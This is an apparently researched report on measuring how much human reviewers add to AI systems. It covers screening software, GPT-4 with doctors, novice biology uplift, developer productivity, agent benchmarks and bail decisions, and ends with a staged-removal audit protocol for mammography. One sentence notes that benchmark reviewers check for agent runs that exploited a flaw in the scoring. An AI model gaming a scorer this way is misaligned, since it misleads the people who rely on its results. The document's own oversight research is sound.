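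The comparison with blood counts is less helpful than it sounds, because laboratories can trust their analysers' results by regularly running samples with known values. A hospital would need an equivalent check for X-rays. If radiologists perform worse with AI than without it, the assistance gain, T − H, is negative, but this doesn't show that the software does better alone.

Warren Gefter, on the other side, said that current software was neither accurate nor comprehensive enough, citing an AI report that described a hip replacement on a chest X-ray. He also argued that radiologists and software can correct each other because they make different kinds of errors. Autonomous reading, he said, would need reliable real-time drift detection, which did not yet exist. Vara announced ATMON nine months later, for a different kind of image.

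The two disagree less than the debate format makes it seem. Gefter accepts that AI does well at narrow tasks such as identifying normal X-rays, which is all ChestLink does. Inventing a hip replacement is a fault of software that writes whole reports. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary against autonomous medical AI, makes the same exception for normal X-rays. It gives ChestLink's sensitivity as 99.9%, but the Danish study it cites found 99.1%.

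Nash and colleagues support autonomous reporting of normal X-rays in principle, because about 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. But they warn that software that sees only the image won't suggest a CT scan for a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need one even if the X-ray is normal. They also worry that radiologists who stop seeing normal X-rays may become less sure of what normal looks like, and that trainees may never learn it. Hospitals would also lose their usual discrepancy audits, which depend on radiologists' reports. Patients also have doubts. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

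## Experiments with language models, people and both together

Screening software only scores images, while a language model such as GPT-4 answers written questions on almost any subject. Newer models also work as agents, running commands and editing files for many steps without a person. Researchers can still measure H, A and T for these models, and the results look much like those from radiology on tasks that end in a single answer. Agents are harder to fit into this scheme because the person working with one does far more than check its output.

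### Reviews of experiments that tested the AI alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. Few of the AI systems were language models. To combine results from different tasks, they expressed each one as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

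The second figure measures the oversight value, T − A, only in experiments where the AI was stronger than the person; in the others, it measures T − H. The results are easier to interpret when the two groups of experiments are separated. Where the AI was stronger, assistance raised people's performance by 0.74, but they still did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Where people were stronger, assistance raised their performance by 0.46, and the oversight value must have been larger than that because the AI alone did worse than the people.

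One set of experiments in the review shows both situations with the same kind of interface and participants:

| Task | Person alone (H) | Person with AI (T) | AI alone (A) | T − H | T − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% | +9 | +17 |

On the task with the larger assistance gain, the person made the AI's results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Chance may exaggerate the −0.54 a little, as with the best readers in the British CAD trial, because the researchers used the same scores to decide whether the person or the AI was stronger and to make the comparison.

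The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the papers, and the October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% cannot help anyone decide whether to remove the person. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

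### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known medical example is the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored their reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of two points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an adjusted 16 points above the doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

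An assistance study would normally report only the two-point gain, and a hospital might conclude that GPT-4 had little to offer. Including the model-alone result gives an oversight value of 2 − 16, or about −14 points. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had prompted the model badly, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial tested none of these explanations.

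Later trials with the same three arms found larger gains from assistance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients in five written cases. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial, 70 clinicians used a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% without the model. The model alone scored 90%.

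| Trial | Assistance gain (T − H), points | Oversight value (T − A), points |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | +2 | about −14 |
| *Management Reasoning*, treatment decisions | +6.5 | −0.9 |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, model's view first | +10 | −5 |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, clinician's view first | +7 | −8 |

The assistance gain varies considerably between trials, but the doctors did not raise the model's score in any of them. This is limited evidence against the doctors, because the oversight value in the treatment trial has a confidence interval from −9.0 to 7.2, so they might have helped or harmed. *From Tool to Teammate* also found no statistically significant differences from the model alone.

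More importantly, GPT-4 scored 92% on cases that a person had already written up, with the symptoms, history and test results that person thought relevant. In a clinic, a doctor has to get that information from the patient, decide what to examine and notice what the patient leaves out.

### Novices in biology, on paper and at the bench

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of written and computer-based tests to people with little biology training. Some participants could only search the internet, while others could also use several language models. Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. But the best model alone scored higher than novices using the models on a molecular biology test (49% versus 25%) and on another set, LAB-Bench (61% versus 42%).

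On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices scored higher with the models (28%) than the best model did alone (21%). Zhang and colleagues think people add more when the questions are open-ended, but the difference may be due more to the information available to the novices than to their judgement. Some participants found questions from this test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Participants could also search the web and compare models, while each model on its own answered a single prompt.

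In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without language models for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants had to find out for themselves how to carry out five tasks, such as keeping cells alive. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

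This null result is imprecise because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three-quarters. The models may have helped somewhat on single tasks. In cell culture, 69% of people succeeded with models and 55% without (p = 0.059), and people with models tended to get further through the procedures across the tasks.

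Even a precise null result would not put an upper limit on what a model could do without the novice. The trial measured whether a beginner could ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the instructions by hand. A laboratory robot, or a trained technician following the model's instructions, would avoid some of those difficulties and introduce others. Hong and colleagues could not include a model-alone group, because a language model cannot do physical laboratory work by itself, so the trial gives no value of A. Guessing A from the assisted results could be very misleading, since in the diagnosis trial GPT-4 gave doctors almost no measurable help but scored far above them when it worked alone.

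Even a clear gain would not have shown that the models could do the work alone. If a procedure has ten steps and a beginner can manage nine, a model that explains the tenth lets the beginner succeed, even if it would get several of the others wrong. In the laboratory, the models were similarly uneven, giving usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often producing wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials in the task that involved assembling DNA. Participants also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, although YouTube cannot do any of the work itself.

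The models in these studies are more than a year old, and newer ones may help novices more. That makes the numbers out of date, but it doesn't change what each study measured.

### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI assistance affects the time programmers take on their ordinary work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

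The developers could ignore the AI whenever they expected it not to help, so good judgement about when to use it would have kept them from losing time. But their judgement was poor. They predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A company that asked these developers whether AI was helping would have got the sign of T − H wrong.

By the time METR repeated the experiment, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The second study began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). They estimate that the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more).

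Those estimates probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, also put people off. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on any one task. Becker and colleagues call the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, although they think AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026.

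Other recent estimates support the same conclusion but depend on stronger assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applies standard economic models to this figure and calculates that coding agents more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

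METR has since tried a design in which no one has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants worked on the same programming problem with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison between two values of T shows how much a newer model improves the team's performance, but not how much of the work the person still does.

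H is getting harder to measure, but this matters less than it might seem for decisions about removing human oversight, because measuring the oversight value doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

### Agents that finish tasks alone

Tests of agents measure A, usually against people working without AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task length, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent has a one-half chance of success. The agents attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limits of the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In another test, agents finished some coding tasks that METR describes as weeks long.

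Agents finish long jobs alone, yet experienced developers in the 2025 trial lost time when they used AI. The results differ partly because the models improved, and partly because the studies used different tasks and people. The developers in the trial knew their projects well. METR's time horizons are based mostly on the times of skilled contractors who had never seen the task before, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An agent that matches such a contractor has not matched a developer with five years' experience of the project.

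The average also doesn't show which tasks fail. In an example from METR, a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would not help with the tasks it always fails. A person could help a great deal with those tasks and little with the ones it always completes, provided the person can tell which are which.

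Agents do less well on work that nobody has prepared for them. The research group Epoch AI tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require the model to find the relevant background itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered a later round with the newest models and found that none of the six reached the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

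Agents struggled even more with a research task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

These results are compatible with the long time horizons. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

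### What the person does besides checking

Mammography software receives each image in a standard form and always does the same task, which nobody has to explain. A programmer working with an agent decides what to ask for and tells it about earlier decisions that the code does not record. The programmer can also stop the agent if it takes a wrong approach, or finish the job if it completes most of the work. Removing the programmer therefore changes the input the agent receives as well as who checks its output.

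An invented example shows the difference this makes. A company gives an agent 100 jobs.

| Arrangement | Usable results |
|---|---|
| Agent alone, with the original requests | 50 |
| Agent alone, after a person has rewritten the requests and added background | 70 |
| Person prepares the requests, stops bad runs and repairs the results | 90 |

If the test used well-specified tasks, A would be 70, and subtracting that from 90 would suggest that the person adds 20 jobs. But if the company dismissed the person, nobody would prepare the requests, and the total would fall by 40, from 90 to 50. Both 50 and 70 are valid measurements of the agent alone, but only 50 describes what would happen after the dismissal.

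Tests of agents already include some human work of this kind. Before a METR test, staff choose the software that connects the model to its tools and adjust it on practice tasks. They restart runs when the equipment fails, and reviewers check the results for runs that exploited a flaw in the scoring. These steps are sensible because METR wants to measure what the model can do under good conditions, but a company that leaves an agent unattended may have nobody to carry them out.

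People can also worsen the result by prompting the model badly. If the doctors in the diagnosis trial did prompt GPT-4 badly, part of the −14 points came from their prompts and not from how they judged its answers. The novices in the biology tests may have asked poor questions too. In such cases an organisation could improve the result by keeping its reviewers and having someone else write the prompts.

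People and models may work better together if they split a task than if both do all of it. *AutoAnalysis* found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, and the tasks that people chose to split may have been easier.

Rejecting an agent's work also leaves more to do than overruling screening software. A radiologist who disagrees with a "normal" result can recall the woman, which is the correct decision if she has cancer, but a programmer who rejects faulty code still has no working code. The value of checking therefore depends on how long the code takes to fix and whether the programmer could have written it faster without the agent.

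Company records suggest that the work of reviewing code is growing. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers produced more code with agents, but reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. As a result, the firms' output rose by less than the programmers' productivity. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 22,000 developers, where review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than the gains from AI.

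The extra revisions show that reviewers are changing what agents produce, but not how often the changes were necessary, because a reviewer can also send back code that would have worked. The figures also don't compare the results of reviewed and unreviewed code, so they can't show what would happen without the reviewers.

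## Study designs that measure the reviewer's contribution directly

Evaluators can learn much about the reviewer's contribution while a person still makes every decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which researchers compute the software's recommendation for every case but show it to the decision maker in only a random half. They can then compare the person alone with the person using the software and, within limits, compare both with the software alone.

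### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

The researchers applied the design to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommends one or the other, based mainly on the person's age and criminal record.

In the paper's notation, Z is 1 if the judge sees the recommendation and 0 if not. D(1) is the decision the judge would make after seeing it, and D(0) is the decision without it. Y(0) is whether the person would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. Statisticians call these potential outcomes because they include what would have happened under the choice not made. A false negative is releasing someone who then commits a new crime, and a false positive is demanding bail from someone who would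 not have committed one.

Researchers can observe Y(0), how a person behaves on a signature bond, only if the judge releases the person on one. Because of this selective labels problem, they can't count the false positives when the judge demands bail instead, so the total is unknown.

Random assignment avoids this problem for T − H. Apart from chance differences, both halves of the trial contain the same share of people who would commit no crime. Suppose that share is 75 in 100, and that the judge releases 60 of them without the score and 57 with it. The number given bail needlessly then rises from 15 to 18. The increase would be 3 whatever the true share, so researchers can measure it without knowing that share.

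Comparing the judge's decisions with the score alone is harder, because no case was decided by the score alone. The table shows the cases in which the judge saw the score.

| Score recommends | Judge decides | Share of cases | Who was right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 57.3% | Same decision, so no difference |
| Bail | Bail | 18.2% | Same decision, so no difference |
| Bail | Release | 17.1% | Known, because the person was released |
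| Release | Bail | 7.4% | Unknown |

Only the last row has unknown outcomes. If all of those people would have committed crimes, the judge was right every time, and if none would have, the score was right every time. These two cases give a lower and an upper bound on the difference. In the other half of the trial, the judge released some similar people, which reduces the unknown outcomes to about 6% of cases.

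Breast screening has the same problem in reverse, because doctors investigate recalls but not normal results. The unknown cases are mostly those that the software flags and the reader dismisses. This helps an evaluator who wants to remove readers only from mammograms that the software classifies as normal. On those mammograms, the reader and the software disagree only when the reader recalls the patient, and the investigation then reveals the outcome. Cancers that both miss stay hidden, but they cancel out of T − A.

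The design also assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's decision, so the judge must not discuss the score with the arrested person. It further assumes that scores shown in earlier cases do not change later decisions. This second assumption is less certain, because a judge could learn from the scores which facts predict crime and apply this to cases without a score, bringing H closer to T.

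### Results of the bail trial

The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. Randomisation ran from mid-2017 to 2019, according to a talk also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2025). The judge disagreed with the score in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 25% after seeing it. In most disagreements, the score was harsher than the judge's decision.

The paper plots its main results but doesn't print the numbers. Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the numbers for new crimes. The upper bounds on total errors are sums of the published numbers.

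| Change in errors per 100 cases | Needless bail | Release followed by a crime | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the score, compared with judge alone | +2.4 | +1.8 | +4.2 |
| Score alone, compared with judge alone | +6.7 to +12.7 | −4.0 to +2.0 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| Score alone, compared with judge with the score | +4.2 to +10.2 | −5.8 to +0.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

The first row shows no evidence that the score helped, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 fewer errors to 11 more, so a small benefit is still possible.

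The oversight value, in the last row, is between −1.6 and +10.4 percentage points when measured by plain accuracy, before allowing for chance. The judge clearly prevented needless bail that following the score would have caused, but may also have released more people who went on to commit crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that replacing the judge makes decisions worse, but for new crimes their test supports this only if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. In the earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put the threshold at 1.63 for failing to appear in court and 0.35 for violent crime.

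The judge also had information that the score lacked. Imai mentions the police officer's account of the arrest and what the defence lawyer says about the person's family and job. This information could explain the judge's advantage, but the trial did not test whether it did.

The researchers also looked for types of case in which the score could safely overrule an unaided judge. They required the score to do better than the judge even if every hidden outcome counted against it. Only some cases with high risk scores and a warning of violence qualified, and following the score in those would have cut errors by at least 0.4 per 100 cases.

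The design needs only a recommendation for each case, so researchers can test new software on the old records. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with the language model Llama 3 and found that following its recommendations would have led to needless bail far more often than the judge's decisions did. But the judge never saw those recommendations, so measuring T, and therefore the oversight value, would require a new trial.

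Shin warns that the data are interim, covering half the cases and half their follow-up, and serve only to illustrate the method. The definition of a correct decision is also narrow. Bail counts as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime if released on a signature bond, even if that person pays the bail and commits the crime anyway.

### A test for replacing individual doctors

A hospital might prefer to remove only its weakest reviewers. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this and applies it to 584 doctors in China, each of whom had assessed more than 300 couples before pregnancy for the risk of an abnormal birth.

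The test compares each doctor's sensitivity and false-positive rate with the software's ROC curve. A doctor below the curve does worse than the software at some threshold, but a doctor with few cases could fall there by chance. The researchers draw a region around each doctor's result to allow for this. They replace the doctor only if a single threshold on the software's curve beats every point in that region on both measures. This rule would replace 175 doctors. A less cautious Bayesian version, which requires a 95% probability that one threshold is better on both measures, would replace 269.

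With those 269 replaced, sensitivity on held-out data rose from 22.6% to 33.2%, and the false-positive rate fell from 20.7% to 18.6%. But these doctors flagged couples who went on to have abnormal births barely more often than other couples, so the result is weak evidence about replacing a good radiologist.

The burden of proof matters more than the choice of method. When Feng and colleagues made replacement the default and required evidence to keep a doctor, only six or seven of the 584 doctors stayed. So for roughly 300 doctors, the data could not justify either keeping or replacing them.

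Much of this uncertainty comes from the small number of cases. A doctor with 300 couples would see about 16 abnormal births. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 33 cancers at the American rate, so a sensitivity estimate of 87% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The test also tends to keep inexperienced doctors, because they have too few cases to fail it. It assumes that each doctor weighs the two kinds of error the same way for every patient, so a doctor who deliberately accepts more false alarms for patients with more to lose may look inaccurate.

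More importantly, the doctors never saw the software's output, so the test compares H with A and measures neither T nor the oversight value.

Feng and colleagues also point out that comparing software with an average reader can be misleading. Suppose the software's sensitivity is always the square root of its false-positive rate. One doctor has a false-positive rate of 4% and a sensitivity of 20%, and another has 36% and 60%. Each doctor matches the software at the same false-positive rate. Their averages are 20% and 40%, but the software reaches a sensitivity of about 45% at a false-positive rate of 20%. It appears to beat the average doctor only because the two doctors use different thresholds.

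### Four designs for a screening programme

| Design | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Three-arm trial | H, A and T, and therefore the oversight value |
| Silent running | H and A on the same cases, but not T |
| Known cancers inserted into the worklist | Part of T: how often assisted readers catch cancers that the software missed |
| Staged removal with a random audit | The software's misses among cleared cases, and the oversight value of the people who audit them |

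**A three-arm trial** randomly assigns patients to review by people alone, people with software, or software alone. It gives the most complete answer but is very large. This estimate assumes that the main outcome is interval cancer, at the rate in MASAI's control group, and uses MASAI's 20% non-inferiority margin. If the workflows were equal, each arm would need about 270,000 women for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. The total would be about 810,000, compared with 660,000 in EDITH. The trial also exposes a third of the women to software alone, whose safety is in doubt.

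Randomising only the women whose mammograms the software clears doesn't make the trial smaller. In the Norwegian data, about 0.9 interval cancers followed per 1,000 of these mammograms. If removing the readers added another 0.13 per 1,000, detecting the increase would take roughly 900,000 women in each group. Having people read the cleared mammograms and counting the cancers they find is far more efficient.

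In **silent running**, as in the NHS test of Google's software, the software assesses mammograms but readers do not see its output, so it does not affect anyone's care. Counting the cancers that readers find among the mammograms the software would have cleared measures what a reviewer adds when working without the output.

PRAIM did not establish whether seeing a "normal" tag makes readers less careful. A programme could test this by showing the tag on a random half of the mammograms that the AI classifies as normal, as in the bail trial. If readers find 0.13 cancers per 1,000 of these mammograms with the tag and 0.23 without it, the trial would need about 280,000 mammograms in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

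**Inserted cases** are a faster way to test readers' attention. A coordinator slips old mammograms with known cancers into the daily list, displays the software's output as usual, and intercepts any recall before a letter goes out. If readers catch 50 of 100 cancers that the software had cleared, their true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. This method does not measure how often such cancers occur or the rate of false alarms. Cancers that earlier readers found are the ones people can see, so the set should also include interval cancers that are visible in hindsight.

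**Staged removal** makes the software's normal results final for a growing share of cases, while people still read a random sample of those cases. The sample has to be random because cases chosen for looking worrying would not represent the rest.

### How large an audit needs to be

If the software misses a share *p* of cases, the chance of finding no misses in *n* audited cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest plausible miss rate, about 3/*n*. An audit that finds no misses needs 3/0.00013, or about 23,000 cases, to exclude a rate as high as the 0.13 per 1,000 that readers found in PRAIM's AI group.

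An audit of that size will usually find at least one miss. If the true rate were 0.13 per 1,000, the expected number of misses would be three. Even at a tenth of that rate, the audit would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one. Each miss found increases the required audit size.

| Misses found | Cases needed to exclude 0.13 per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23,000 |
| 1 | 36,000 |
| 2 | 48,000 |
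| 3 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 81,000 |

An average PRAIM site would clear about 13,000 mammograms a year. If it audited a tenth of them, it would need almost 18 years to audit 23,000. Twelve sites together would need about a year and a half, but a pooled result can hide a fault at one of them. Reading time is less of an obstacle, because at PRAIM's 39 seconds per tagged examination, one person could read 23,000 in about 250 hours.

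The formula counts only the misses that the auditor notices. In the British experiment, readers without CAD output caught 46% of the unusually hard cancers that CAD had not marked at all, and readers who saw the output caught 21%. If an auditor catches 46% of misses, an audit of 23,000 cases that finds none excludes only true miss rates above 0.28 per 1,000. If the auditor catches 21%, the limit is 0.62 per 1,000.

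Auditors should therefore not see the software's output. The programme should also mix audit cases into the ordinary worklist, among mammograms that the software did not clear. If an auditor's list contains only cases that the software cleared, the auditor will soon expect to find nothing, even with the label removed.

A blinded reader also misses cancers, including some that the software missed. Adding one reader can therefore estimate how many more cancers a single reader would find, but not how many the software marks as normal. To estimate the second number, the audit needs two independent readers with access to earlier mammograms, and follow-up through cancer registries and the next screen. A random subsample could also have a more sensitive test such as MRI, though this would lead to some overdiagnosis.

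### A specimen protocol

The following protocol is for a hypothetical programme that uses two readers without software and wants software alone to report low-risk mammograms. Its sizes and rates are based on PRAIM, but a real programme would have to choose its own margins.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | Women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites, each screening about 23,000 women a year. Women with symptoms, implants or unreadable images keep double reading. |
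| Low-risk cases | Mammograms below a fixed score, about 57% of the total, using one version of the software |
| Comparator | The programme's original double reading |
| Stage 1 | Silent running until the software has cleared 250,000 mammograms, all of which two people read as usual |
| Stage 2 | For two years, random assignment of women to double reading or to the new workflow, in which two people read only the mammograms that the software does not clear |
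| Audit | Two people also read a random quarter of the cleared mammograms in the new workflow, mixed in with the others |
| Main endpoints | Stage 1: cancers that readers find among cleared mammograms. Stage 2: interval cancers within two years. |
| Other endpoints | Needless recalls, size and stage of cancers, reading time |
| Margins | Stage 1: fewer than 0.25 cancers per 1,000 cleared mammograms. Stage 2: a rise in interval cancers of less than 20%. Both apply to the upper end of the confidence interval. |
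| Stopping rule | Seven or more cancers in the first 13,000 audited mammograms, or 14 or more in 39,000 |

Stage 1 would take about 19 months. Its margin corresponds to about 2% of the cancers found at screening, and the programme passes if readers find no more than 49 cancers among the 250,000. The programme has about an 86% chance of passing if the true rate is 0.17 per 1,000, as in PRAIM overall, and a 15% chance if the rate is 0.23.

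Stage 2 would include about 276,000 women in each group. It could not detect a loss as small as the Stage 1 margin, but it is meant to catch larger, unexpected effects, such as people reading differently once the easy cases have gone. Readers in both groups work without the software's output, because a gain from assistance could otherwise hide a loss from removal. A programme that also wants to use the software as an aid should add a third group. The audited women did have readers, so the analysis should leave them out and give correspondingly more weight to the other cleared cases.

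The stopping rule would cause a false alarm less than 2% of the time if the rate stayed at 0.17 per 1,000. If the rate tripled, the rule would stop the trial more than nine times in ten, though perhaps only after many months. The protocol therefore also needs faster triggers. A site returns to double reading of every mammogram if any of these happens:

- The audit reaches its stopping limit, in which case all 12 sites return.
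- The share of mammograms that the software clears moves by more than four percentage points in a month.
- The site changes an X-ray machine or the manufacturer changes the software. Removal resumes only after a new period of silent running.
- Readers start missing inserted cancers that they caught in Stage 1, because the audit then can't be trusted.

Writing these limits down in advance lets outsiders check them, which they cannot do with the unpublished limits of Vara's ATMON. Each site must also keep enough readers available to resume full reading within two weeks. After a trigger, two people read every mammogram that the software has cleared since the last satisfactory check. This takes about 70 hours of work for three months of cleared mammograms at one site.

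No reader is removed outside the trial until the interval cancer results arrive, two years after the last woman's screen. If those results show that the new workflow has failed, every site returns to double reading, even if the audit found nothing wrong.
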